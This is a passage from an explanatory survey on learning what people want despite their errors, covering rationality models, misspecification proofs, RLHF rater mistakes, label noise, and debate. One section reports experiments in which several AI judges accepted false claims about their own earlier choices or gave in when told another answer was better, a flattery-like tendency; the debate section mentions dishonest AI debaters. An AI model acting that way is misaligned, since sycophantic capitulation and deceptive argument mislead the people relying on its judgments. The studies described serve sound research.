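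The experiments were more reassuring than this calculation. In small grid worlds, simulated people could stop at a waypoint worth 1 point or continue past lava to a goal worth more, and 30% of their moves did not go as intended. The system had to infer the value of the goal. A short-sighted person often stops at the waypoint, so a system that assumes patience underestimates the goal. Hong and her co-authors made the simulated people increasingly short-sighted, or increasingly overconfident about controlling their moves. The error in the inferred reward grew with the error in the system's model of the person, but less than proportionally.

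They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a falling spacecraft onto a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The system had to infer where the pad was, and its inference steadily improved as the researchers shifted the assumed model from near-perfect play towards a program that imitated the ten players. But the test had only one unknown number, and the "true" human behaviour was itself a model fitted to the ten people's combined play. The result shows that the worst case doesn't always happen, but not how often it would happen with something as complicated as Ruth's week.

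### Which mistakes the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked exactly how a person may deviate from a model before the system draws the wrong conclusion from unlimited data. The weaker of their two standards of success requires the inferred reward function to identify the same best policies as the true one, and the stricter requires it to rank all policies in the same order. They compared perfect rationality, Boltzmann rationality and *maximal causal entropy*, a model in which people seek reward but also keep their actions as random as possible.

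| Assumed model | Finds the best policies | Ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Tolerates no error | Not even when the model is right |
| Boltzmann rationality | If the best action is always the most likely one | If only β is wrong |
| Maximal causal entropy | Under a condition that is hard to state in plain terms | If only the weight on randomness is wrong |

Suppose Ruth takes soup on 50% of days, cake on 30% and fruit on 20%. She likes soup best and fruit second best, but often doesn't notice the fruit. A system that assumes Boltzmann rationality correctly concludes that soup is her favourite, so it orders what she wants as long as there is soup. When the soup runs out, it orders cake, although she would rather have fruit.

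The Boltzmann model therefore works despite many kinds of slips, provided that Ruth chooses what is best for her more often than any other option. If she wants to go to the gym but stays on the sofa four times out of five, the system infers that she prefers the sofa. Adjusting β can't help, because no positive β makes the worse option more likely than the better one.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong account of how the person's actions affect the world. In 2024, Skalse and Abate proved that even a slightly wrong discount rate can lead to very wrong conclusions, though in 2023 they had presumed the error would be small. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. For any two different discount rates, however close, there are rewards for which the error is about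 0.5, which they call very large. This is awkward for designers because published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

This is because a reward function can contain large amounts that nearly cancel. Suppose Ruth gains 990 points when she enters the gym and loses 1,000 when she leaves the next day. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, the later loss counts as 990 points today, so the visit is worth nothing. With a factor of 0.98, the loss counts as 980, so the visit is worth 10 points. If everything else in her day is worth about 1 point, this small change in the factor makes the gym go from worthless to the best part of her day.

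They also showed that two people can behave almost identically and still have opposite rankings. Under the Boltzmann model, someone who takes cake 50.1% of the time slightly prefers cake, while someone who takes it 49.9% of the time slightly prefers fruit. A small error in observing behaviour can make one look like the other. If Ruth is nearly indifferent, this error does her very little harm, but the 2024 measure doesn't include the size of rewards, so the error registers as a complete reversal. Ruth would also choose almost at random if she had strong wants and a very low β, and in that case the reversal would matter.

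Skalse and Abate criticise the distance measure that Hong and her co-authors used. By that measure, doubling all of Ruth's rewards produces a large change even though her rankings stay the same, and two sets of tiny rewards can be close even if they rank everything in opposite orders. They also object that the data rarely identify a single reward function, and that nobody has established when log-concavity holds. These criticisms of the theorem are fair, but they affect the Lunar Lander experiment less, because numerical distance is a sensible way to compare landing pad positions.

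The two groups' results are compatible. In Hong's experiments, the unknown reward was a single number, so it couldn't contain large amounts that cancel out. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true one remains among them. A designer could therefore describe Ruth's wants with a few quantities that a person can inspect, such as the value of a free evening, instead of letting the system attach any number to any event. If she also cares about something missing from the list, the system will attribute its effects on her choices to the listed quantities.

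### Why β still matters

The Boltzmann model tolerates any error in β if the system has unlimited data about one person. Real systems have little data, and often combine data from several people or several kinds of evidence. Errors in β can therefore matter in practice, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating human rationality can have "dire effects".

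Suppose a system considers it equally likely that Ruth prefers cake by 1 point or fruit by 1 point, and then sees her take cake once. If the true β is 1, the system should now be 73% sure that she prefers cake. If it assumes a β of 5, it becomes 99.3% sure, so a single mistaken choice by Ruth could leave it nearly certain of the wrong preference. If it assumes 0.5, it becomes only 62% sure and needs more observations than necessary to learn what she prefers. After a hundred lunches at which she took cake 73 times, the system would conclude that she prefers cake under any of the three values.

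*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test that fits this reasoning. The researchers simulated people with four levels of rationality, from random to optimal, and trained their system on each with all four values of β. The effect of a wrong value depended on the amount of data, and slightly underestimating rationality appeared better than overestimating it.

Comparisons between people also depend on β. Suppose Ruth and Tom both want the quiet meeting room. It is worth 1 point to Ruth, who chooses carefully, with a β of 2, and 3 points to Tom, who chooses hastily, with a β of 0.5. Ruth picks the room 88% of the time and Tom 82% of the time. A system that assumes a β of 1 for both estimates the room's value as 2 points for Ruth and 1.5 for Tom, so it gives the room to Ruth even though Tom values it more. Each estimate is the room's true value to that person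 multiplied by their β. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) deals with this by estimating a separate β for each person and dividing by it.

The same problem arises when a system learns from one person in several ways, since Ruth may compare two timetables carefully but demonstrate her ideal week carelessly. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* recommends fitting β to real data for each kind of feedback. In simulations and a user study, this improved the inferred rewards even when people had systematic biases, probably because a lower β keeps the system from inferring too much from biased choices, although it doesn't correct the biases.

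Researchers still often set β by hand. *MAVRL* (2026), a method that combines several kinds of feedback, sets it to 5 for simulated comparisons, so a simulated person choosing between options 1 point apart picks the better one more than 99% of the time. Tests on such simulated people can show that a method works if its model of human choice is right, but not how well it works with real people. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets β vary from one judgment to the next instead of using one value per person.

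### Learning the errors from data

A designer can let a system learn people's biases instead of building them in by hand, as Shah and colleagues tried in 2019. They simulated twelve kinds of people, half of them with added noise, on random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Each method had to infer the rewards from 8,000 demonstrations. The researchers then calculated how much of the maximum reward a planner would earn using the inferred rewards.

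| Method | Average over all twelve | Naive hyperbolic discounter | Boltzmann-rational person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect rationality | 67.0% | 86.4% | 8.5% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 74.4% | 90.7% |
| Network that learns biases, with rewards known in 7,000 cases | 89.5% | 91.1% | 91.4% |
| Network that learns biases, starting from near-rationality | 86.4% | 87.5% | 91.3% |
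| Network that learns biases from scratch | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planner instead of a network | 71.9% | 96.1% | 8.7% |

Learning the biases raised the average by about 10 points over the better of the two fixed assumptions, but the network's imprecise planning lowered it by slightly more. For rational demonstrators, an exact planner earned 98.1% and the network that learned from known rewards earned 86.9%. The exact planner also did well with the hyperbolic discounter, which it was not built to model. A person in such a grid may dawdle or give in to a temptation but often still ends up at the best square, and the system mainly needs to learn which square that is. The exact planner failed when people made random moves, because it treated each move as deliberate.

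The network that learned both wants and biases from scratch predicted 72.4% of a rational demonstrator's moves in new grids, more than any other method, but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. A designer who compared the methods only by their predictions would have chosen the one that was worst at inferring rewards. The underdetermination theorem would lead us to expect this mismatch, because many combinations of wants and biases predict the same moves.

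A bias that the designer models correctly can even help the system infer what people want. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that in all three of their simulated environments, some kinds and amounts of irrationality led to better inference than rational behaviour did. They also proved that some irrational behaviour can be arbitrarily more informative than rational behaviour. They find this encouraging, because it is probably easier to learn how people are irrational than to make them rational. Suppose Ruth is on her way to a dinner that matters more to her than any cake. If she is rational, she walks past the bakery whether she likes cake a little or a lot, so the system learns nothing about how much she likes it. If she is short-sighted, she goes in only if she likes cake a lot. But the advantage requires the right model. A system that assumed she was patient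 would see her in the bakery and conclude that cake matters more to her than dinner.

People may also change while the system watches them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for handling uncertain or error-prone people assumed a fixed policy, and it instead models a person who is still learning. In her first week at a new canteen, Ruth may try every dish once, so her choices would show more about her curiosity than about her tastes. Hong and her co-authors had simulated a similar case with Lunar Lander pilots at different stages of training. The less a pilot had learned, the more the pilot differed from the assumed model and the worse the inferred rewards were.

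### People who know that the system is watching

Someone who knows that a system is learning from her may act differently to teach it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares *literal* people, who simply pursue what they want, with *pedagogic* people, who choose actions that show what they want.

In their example, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is as likely to walk on it as on the pavement, but a teacher always walks on it to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts undecided and sees Ruth take the pavement. It becomes two-thirds sure that grass is forbidden if it assumes she is literal, and certain if it assumes she is teaching. That certainty is unjustified if Ruth was just walking home.

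Milli and Dragan proved that in any task where a person and a robot share a goal, a literal robot paired with a person who teaches does at least as well as a robot that expects teaching paired with a literal person. The teacher has adapted to the literal robot, so she does at least as well with it as a literal person would. A literal person can't do better with a robot that expects teaching, because the literal robot is the best partner for a literal person.

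They then used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through coloured grids. Each of three colours could be safe or carry a points penalty, which made eight possible reward functions. One group played only for points. The other group was told that a learner would see their path and that the learner's points would be added to their own. As the proof predicted, wrongly assuming that a person was teaching did more harm than wrongly assuming that they were not. But even with the people who were trying to teach, the literal robot did slightly better than the robot that expected teaching, although the difference was not statistically significant.

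One reason is that people vary. Only 70% of the people trying to teach fit the teaching model better than the literal model. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the robot that used the teaching model fell to 90% accuracy, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. But 90% would still have been higher than the literal robot's accuracy, so real people must also have deviated from the teaching model in ways that nobody had identified.

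Giving the robot a more accurate mixture of the two models didn't help. Milli and Dragan use a mathematical example to explain why better predictions can lead to worse inferences. Suppose that on three of nine evenings Ruth wanted company, and phoned her sister twice and watched television once. On the other six she wanted rest, and watched television twice and went to bed early four times. In an accurate model, she watches television on a third of the evenings of either kind. If the system assumes that both wants are equally common, it can't infer from her watching television which one she has. A less accurate model raises that figure to two-thirds for the evenings she wanted rest. With this model, the system is two-thirds sure that television means rest, which is correct, since she wanted rest on two of the three television evenings. The second model does better only because its error cancels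 the system's mistaken assumption about how common each want is, so improving one part of a system can make the whole worse.

### Options that the person never considered

Every inference from a choice also depends on the alternatives. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one she notices. A system that assumes she also considered a cheaper packet concludes that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

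The set of alternatives is clear when a system asks Ruth to compare two timetables, but much less clear when the system watches what she does. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) sets out the usual assumptions, which treat a comparison as a choice between the two options shown and a demonstration as a choice among all possible courses of action, but nobody considers all of those before planning a week.

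Freedman and her co-authors simulated people and robots in four grids of 20 by 20 squares, some with lava. They gave the person and the robot's model of the person different sets of routes, and ran 24 tests for each way the sets can differ. The loss in the table is relative to what the robot would have achieved if it had known the person's real options.

| Which set contains the best route | Robot's assumed set, compared with the real one | Average loss |
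|---|---|---|
| Both | Smaller | 0.04 |
| Both | Larger | −0.04 |
| Both | Partly different | −0.001 |
| Only the robot's | Larger | 0.228 |
| Only the robot's | Partly different | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most errors didn't change what the robot did. If the person had picked the best route of all, it helped slightly for the robot to assume she had more options than she did. The robot wrongly inferred that she had rejected the other routes, but she would have rejected them if she had known about them.

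In the bottom row, the person's choice can be the worst of the routes that the robot thinks she considered. Suppose all her real options cross lava and she takes the least bad one. If the robot believes that several shorter, safer routes were available to her, it infers that she likes long walks and lava, when in fact she dislikes both. The largest loss in this row was 24.7, and that single test accounts for half of the row's average, so the average is a poor guide to how often such reversals happen.

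The choice sets in these tests were mostly random. In a further test, Freedman and colleagues gave the person a plausible human habit of considering only routes that end at the goal. The robot also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, and this one extra route caused a loss of 0.67.

They suggest that designers err towards a large assumed set, which makes the reversals in the bottom row less likely. That is sensible if the designer doesn't know what the person can do, but it is bad advice for the peanuts, where the assumed set is already too large and the designer should find out what the shopper noticed. Similarly, if the planner's app showed Ruth only Tuesday and Friday for the dentist, her choice of Tuesday is no evidence that she dislikes Wednesdays.

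The Boltzmann formula's predictions also depend on how a designer counts options. Suppose Ruth likes cake and fruit equally and takes each half the time. If the system lists two identical slices of cake as separate options, the formula predicts that she will take fruit only a third of the time. Because she still takes fruit half the time, the system infers that she prefers it.

### Checking a model before acting on it

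The clearest sign that a model is wrong is that a person makes a choice it rules out. Freedman and her co-authors recommend that a robot fall back on a safe default behaviour when it sees such a choice. The Boltzmann model gives every choice some probability, so the designer has to look for unlikely choices that people make more often than it predicts. If the model predicts that Ruth will take fruit on 5% of days and she takes it on 30%, the model or the reward is wrong.

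The pattern of a model's errors can show what is wrong with it. Random slips should be equally common at noon and at midnight for choices of equal importance. If Ruth's unexpected choices cluster late in the evening, tiredness is a better explanation than random slips. To test for hyperbolic discounting, the planner can offer her the same two options at a long and a short delay. For example, it can ask her on Sunday, and again on Friday, whether she wants to go to the gym on Friday.

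Accurate predictions are not enough, as the network that learned from scratch showed. The designer also needs cases in which Ruth's wants are known from another source. If she has said she wants to catch her flights, a system that infers from her late departures that she enjoys missing them has failed, however well it predicts when she leaves home. Skalse and Abate's results suggest also repeating the inference with slightly different discount rates and assumptions about what her actions lead to. If the recommended week changes completely, the data don't support any recommendation, and the planner should ask her.

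A system can also show people what it has inferred. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes two experiments, one with 450 people on moral dilemmas and one with 449 people on films. In one version, the system fitted a model to a person's choices, put the three most important inferences into words, and let the person affirm or remove each one. Ruth could remove "prefers the sofa to the gym" in a few seconds, but this check would not catch a wrong inference that she misread or was too polite to reject.

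A simple model is safer than a rich one when the designer isn't sure the rich model's assumptions hold. The robot that expected a teacher drew strong conclusions from things Ruth *didn't* do, and those conclusions were worthless if she wasn't teaching. A planner that uses a Boltzmann model with a low β draws weaker conclusions and has more left to ask about. This model is a reasonable default for choices that people usually get right, such as the day of a dentist's appointment, and for the first weeks with a new user.

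The simple model stops being safe when someone regularly does the opposite of what she wants, because more data then makes the system more confident in the wrong answer. To schedule Ruth's gym sessions, the planner needs a model of tiredness or hyperbolic discounting, and evidence that the model fits her. Until it has that evidence, it can book sessions that are free to cancel, so that a wrong guess in either direction does her little harm.

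## Collecting judgments from people who err

A company that sells planners can't spend months watching each customer before the product becomes useful, so it usually starts with a language model and trains it on the judgments of paid strangers, known as *raters* or annotators. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), relies on the Boltzmann formula, which allows for random errors but not for errors that many raters make in the same direction.

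### RLHF in four steps

Suppose the company wants its planner to write better timetables. Every step after the first assumes something about the raters:

1. The language model writes two timetables for the same request.
2. A rater picks the better one. This assumes that she can tell which is better and would pick the same one tomorrow.
3. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to score timetables in a way that fits the raters' choices. This assumes that the choices follow the Boltzmann formula, usually with the same β for every rater and every comparison.
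4. The language model writes many more timetables, and training reinforces whatever scores well. This assumes that the raters would agree with the scores of timetables they never saw.

In the third step, training reduces a penalty for each comparison:

$$\text{penalty}=-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

where the two r's are the scores of the chosen and the rejected timetable. If the chosen one already scores 1 point higher, the penalty is 0.31. If the rater clicked on the wrong one by accident, the penalty is 1.31, and training moves the scores towards her mistake.

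*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that developers commonly treat each choice as a random draw from the preferences of a whole population, often without realising it. If 60% of people want full evenings and 40% hate them, the reward model learns a mild preference for full evenings that nobody holds. Direct preference optimisation, a popular variant, trains the language model directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it makes the same assumptions about the raters.

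### Raters who don't notice a swap

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters know what they have chosen. The method comes from a 2005 experiment in which people chose between photographs of faces. The experimenters secretly swapped the photographs before asking people to explain their choice, and people noticed only 13% of the swaps. Psychologists call this failure *choice blindness*.

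Wu recruited 50 online workers, who each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After ten of the comparisons, a new page showed one of the two answers and asked them why they had picked it. In four of these ten cases, it was the answer they had rejected, shown under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

The participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% passed without comment. Language models sorted the explanations by which answer they matched, and Wu reports that people checked their work:

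| Explanation | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Says that the page shows the wrong answer | 9% |
| Fits the answer the participant had picked | 34.5% |
| Fits the substituted answer | 21% |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% |

In one case, the question was why people call Lucifer the morning star. The participant picked an answer about the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

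Fifty people are enough to show that most raters in this set-up don't object. Even if the true detection rate were twice as high, more than 80% of swaps would pass without objection. But the 200 trials are not independent, because 39 participants never objected and the other 11 made all 18 objections. So Wu's margin of error, 86% to 94%, is probably too narrow, and the sample is too small to show which kinds of raters notice more.

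Wu concludes that people construct preferences while answering instead of retrieving stable ones. The unnoticed swaps don't prove this. Participants could no longer see both answers, so they had to remember which of two unfamiliar paragraphs they had picked. Someone can forget a paragraph and still prefer it on seeing it again. In a third of the cases, the explanation fitted the original choice, which suggests that the preference had survived. Nine participants who never objected later described the swap in a questionnaire, so some people notice and say nothing. Only the 21% who gave reasons for the substituted answer clearly fit Wu's interpretation, and even they might have returned to their first choice on seeing both answers again.

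The swap also came after the click. An ordinary RLHF platform stores the click itself, so this kind of blindness doesn't put a wrong label into the data. Wu cites earlier experiments in which swaps changed people's later choices between faces and even their voting intentions. Those experiments are better evidence that preferences can shift, though a rating platform has no reason to show people false records of their choices.

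A direct way to test whether judgments are stable is to ask people the same question twice. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters compared pairs of answers, then compared the same pairs three days later without seeing their earlier choices. Their "slightly better" judgments were so inconsistent that the researchers left them out of the main tests and kept only the "much better" ones. Ten people is a very small sample, but the result suggests that clear preferences are fairly stable but close ones often aren't, which is a more limited conclusion than Wu's.

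### AI judges under the same test

Many developers now replace some raters with AI judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that human labels are expensive and machine labels can be brittle. Wu gave fifteen language models 200 pairs of answers each. After a model chose an answer and explained why, Wu falsely told it that it had chosen the other one and asked it to elaborate.

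Nine of the models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. When the experimenter instead described the choice correctly but said the other answer was much better, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. This tendency is related to the flattery that trained models show towards users.

Wu also asked the models to choose without giving reasons, so that they had less of their own text to check the claim against. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false claim in 51.7% of cases, up from 1.5%. But only four of the fifteen models became significantly worse, and six still caught nearly every false claim.

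Most of the models, such as GPT-4o-mini, were small or are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about the best current judges. A pipeline can avoid both problems by asking the judge once and storing the answer without further discussion. The results matter more if AI judges have to defend their verdicts to people or to other AIs.

### How many wrong labels it takes

Wu then tested how much wrong labels harm reward models. He took a public set of 160,800 comparisons, reversed the labels on a random share of them, and trained two small reward models on the result. He measured how often the trained models agreed with the labels of 8,552 other comparisons (their accuracy), and by how many points they scored the preferred answer above the rejected one (their *margin*).

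Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the margin of the smaller model, and reversing 32.6% halved that of the larger one. Accuracy barely moved. These are the figures for the smaller model:

| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy | Pairs ranked differently from the model trained on unaltered labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

The Boltzmann formula explains the difference between accuracy and margin. Suppose raters prefer timetable A to B 90% of the time, a margin of 2.2 points. If someone reverses a random fifth of the labels, A wins 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% of the time, and the fitted margin drops to 1.05. A still scores higher, so the model's accuracy on this pair doesn't change.

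A smaller margin does little harm by itself, because it is like a lower β applied to everyone. More worryingly, the last column of the table shows that with limited data, wrong labels also change which answer scores higher. A developer who looks only at accuracy may not notice. As the labels got worse, the reward model also relied more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with unaltered labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed. Reversals did the most damage when Wu concentrated them on close comparisons, which raters also answer least consistently.

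To see the effect on a finished system, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 requests and used the corrupted reward models to pick the best. With half the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random ones, as judged by the reward model with unaltered labels. This is expected, since labels that are wrong half the time contain no information. The corrupted models' top scores also rose with the number of answers, which Wu finds alarming. Top scores rise this way even when they mean nothing, because the highest of 64 numbers is at least as high as the highest of any eight of them, so a rising score is no evidence that a system is improving.

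The 91% and the 16.3% measure different things, because failing to notice a swap is different from giving a wrong label. The dataset also contained errors before any labels were reversed, since its creators agreed with their own raters only about 63% of the time. Wu points out that commercial reward models are far larger and may tolerate more errors.

### Lowering β for suspect comparisons

Random reversals shrink the right answer's lead but don't make the wrong answer win. A mistake that most raters share is a harder case, because the wrong answer then gets the most votes. A well-known example is a 1983 puzzle about Linda, a bright philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

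Horter and colleagues, in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, ask an AI judge to estimate the probability D that a cognitive bias produced a rater's choice. They then give each comparison its own β:

$$\beta=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-D)}}$$

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how steeply it falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, two comparisons come out like this:

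| Estimated probability of bias, D | k(θ − D) | β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | −3 | 0.05 |

The estimate depends on both the question and the rater's answer. A rater with statistical training who answers the Linda puzzle correctly keeps a high β, although the puzzle misleads most people.

At the start of training, when both answers have the same score, each comparison pushes the scores apart with a force proportional to its β. Suppose three raters fall for the Linda puzzle and one doesn't. If the judge gives the first three a D of 0.8 and the fourth a D of 0.2, the three together push toward the wrong answer with a force of about 0.14, and the fourth pushes toward the correct answer with a force of 0.95, so the correct answer gets the higher score. With any fixed β, the wrong answer would get the higher score.

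The results fit this reasoning. Horter and her co-authors trained a language model on a large set of questions designed to trigger 29 kinds of bias. Before this training, the model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. Afterwards, the figures were:

| Biased labels for each unbiased one | β fixed at 1 | β adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

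Other fixed values of β, and random ones, did about as badly as β = 1 when biased labels outnumbered the others three to one. The adjustment also beat a fixed β on a second set of questions, but the test used only 21 questions, and the gain over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

Horter and colleagues simulated biased raters by taking questions with a known best answer and labelling the biased answer as the preferred one in, for example, three cases out of four. Real raters don't divide so neatly into biased and unbiased, and their biases may be harder to recognise than textbook examples. The method also depends heavily on the judge. Compared with a fixed β, the trained model improved by over 80 percentage points on the 21 kinds of bias that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point on the four kinds where the judge was close to guessing.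 The researchers also corrected the judge by using 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the kinds on which it was systematically wrong, then reversing its verdicts on those kinds.

If every rater makes the same mistake, lowering β doesn't help much. The flagged comparisons all err in the same direction, and no other comparisons counteract them, so the reward model still learns the mistake, only more slowly.

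Somebody also has to decide what counts as a bias. Suppose Ruth is exhausted on the night of a concert but goes because she has paid for the ticket. Psychologists call this the sunk cost fallacy, since the money is gone either way, and a judge trained on textbook examples would probably flag her choice. But she may also go because she likes to finish what she starts, or because her sister is looking forward to it. Lowering β would then remove a value from the data. Horter and her co-authors acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but answer that they reinterpret choices only where long-running experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. That answer is good for Linda, where the mistake follows from the rules of probability. It is weaker for the concert, because the experiments can show that past spending influences people but not that Ruth should have stayed at home.

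### Why Irving and Askell asked for social scientists

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, both then at OpenAI, argued that researchers should study raters' errors before relying on their judgments. The paper starts with a simple plan to ask people a huge number of questions about what they want, train a model on the answers, and have the AI act on it. If people always answered correctly, only the machine learning could go wrong. But people have biases, lack specialist knowledge, and can't work through very large problems, such as designing the best transit system. The plan's success therefore depends partly on facts about people, which most safety researchers weren't trained to establish.

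Irving and Askell define a correct answer as roughly what someone would say if she knew everything relevant, had unlimited time to think and had learned about her own biases. Philosophers call this *reflective equilibrium*. They admit that real people may not have a well-defined one. The definition is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, because it gives Ruth's considered judgment more weight than her first reaction.

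Irving and Askell's main example of a method is *debate*, in which two AIs argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. Suppose Ruth asks where to go on holiday. One AI says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that her passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes two weeks. Ruth doesn't need to know anything about passports beforehand, as long as she can follow the objection and the reply. The hope is that an honest debater can always expose a dishonest one, but a biased judge may reward arguments that appeal to her bias, and debate would then make the bias worse. Irving and Askell suspect that debate works for judges above some level of ability and fails below it, and that nobody knows which side most people are on.

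AIs couldn't yet debate in ordinary language in 2019, so the researchers proposed that people take every role in the debate. They tried this informally with two computer scientists, one honest and one lying, and a judge without specialist knowledge. In one trial, the judge believed the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question that the honest debater never noticed. In a later trial, judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them identified the honest debater. Two informal trials are weak evidence, but they suggest that the outcome can depend heavily on details such as whether the judge may interrupt.

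The argument for such research doesn't require psychologists to fully understand people. Experimenters can train the judges, select the best ones or drop questions that people answer badly. Irving and Askell hoped to find "superjudges", like the amateur forecasters who regularly predict world events better than many professionals. It may also be enough to learn that one way of asking is reliably better than another.

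Their biggest worry was that an experiment could approve a method that later fails. Researchers can score the judges only on questions with known answers, but the method is meant for questions without them. People may also be worse liars than a trained AI. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which an AI beat elite debaters, strengthen this worry. AI systems can now debate, so experimenters no longer need people to imitate them, but they still have to find out how well people judge.

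### The UK institute's agenda

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has turned several of Irving and Askell's questions into research problems. AISI's *Cognitive Science* asks whether these changes would improve the judgments used in training:

- **Confidence weighting:** give more weight to judgments about which a rater is sure, or to raters whose confidence matches their accuracy.
- **Pooling:** combine the judgments of several raters.
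- **Deliberation:** let raters discuss a comparison before they decide.
- **Time to reflect:** let raters think longer, although they will then produce fewer judgments.
- **AI help:** give raters an assistant that is weaker than the system they are judging.

If each of three raters is right 70% of the time and they err independently, their majority is right 78% of the time. With five such raters, the figure rises to 84%. But if each is right 40% of the time, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time, so pooling their judgments makes a shared bias worse.

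By the same figures, a slow judgment that takes as long as three quick ones has to be right more than 78% of the time to be worth the extra time. This threshold changes if haste leads everyone to make the same mistake, because three quick judgments would then just repeat it. AISI adds that people should decide very easy and very hard comparisons quickly and spend longer on those in between.

The agenda assumes that each output has a true quality that someone could in theory discover. This assumption fits computer code, which either works or doesn't, better than it fits Ruth's free Thursday. The value of her Thursday depends on her, so strangers can all agree about it and still be wrong.

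### What the experiments have found

A Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), tested pooling, confidence and AI help together. Online workers checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Single raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote of five or six raters was right 80.6% of the time. An AI that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time.

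The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority of raters was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is small because the 280 sentences are only about 15% of the total. The researchers also chose the 62% limit using the same data, which makes the result look slightly better than it is.

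They then gave different groups of raters different kinds of help with the difficult sentences. When raters saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did much better if the AI was right but significantly worse than unaided raters if it was wrong. Showing only search results and quotations worked best. It raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, and did no harm where the AI was wrong. Showing raters two AI analyses with opposite conclusions, a very short form of debate, didn't help.

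In a later round, when the raters had more practice, single unaided raters were right 82.7% of the time. The quotations no longer helped, and the AI's full analysis, with its verdict and confidence, now made raters less accurate. The study's best overall accuracy, 91.3%, came from combining the AI with raters who saw quotations. Jain and colleagues compared these raters with an earlier, less practised group, so some of the gain probably came from practice. Between groups in the same round, the quotations raised accuracy on the difficult sentences by only 4 points.

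Other studies also find that raters trust AI too much. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked an AI's entries in tables of emissions data. Those with a more favorable view of AI corrected fewer of its errors, and paying the best performers extra made no meaningful difference. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two experiments on judges who see the answer of an AI that is usually right, and finds that it is hard to give such judges useful help.

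Pooling works better when the raters err in different ways. *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (2025) reports that groups of people recognised emotions more accurately than GPT-4o, even when the researchers pooled many runs of the model. Adding more runs improved accuracy very little, probably because the same model tends to repeat its mistakes. Groups that combined people with GPT-4o did best. Recognising an emotion is a different task from choosing the better answer, but a company that pools ten copies of one AI judge should expect the same problem.

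The evidence on debate is mildly encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after two AIs had argued about them. Accuracy rose by 15.2% among people with mainstream beliefs but by only 4.7% among sceptics, so debate was least helpful to the people whose prior beliefs misled them most. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, and that those who were very confident afterwards were more often right. This supports confidence weighting, at least after a debate. The data don't support the paper's further claim that the benefit carries over to related topics. Accuracy on those topics was 50.6% before and 58.4% after, but the statistical test gave a p-value of 1.0, the weakest result possible.

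All these experiments scored people on questions with a right answer, so they show how to reduce factual errors, such as a rater's belief that a restaurant opens on Mondays. They provide much less evidence on how to reduce errors in judging what someone values. Developers may not be using these methods. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading laboratory using methods such as debate in production.

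### Testing a feedback process before training on it

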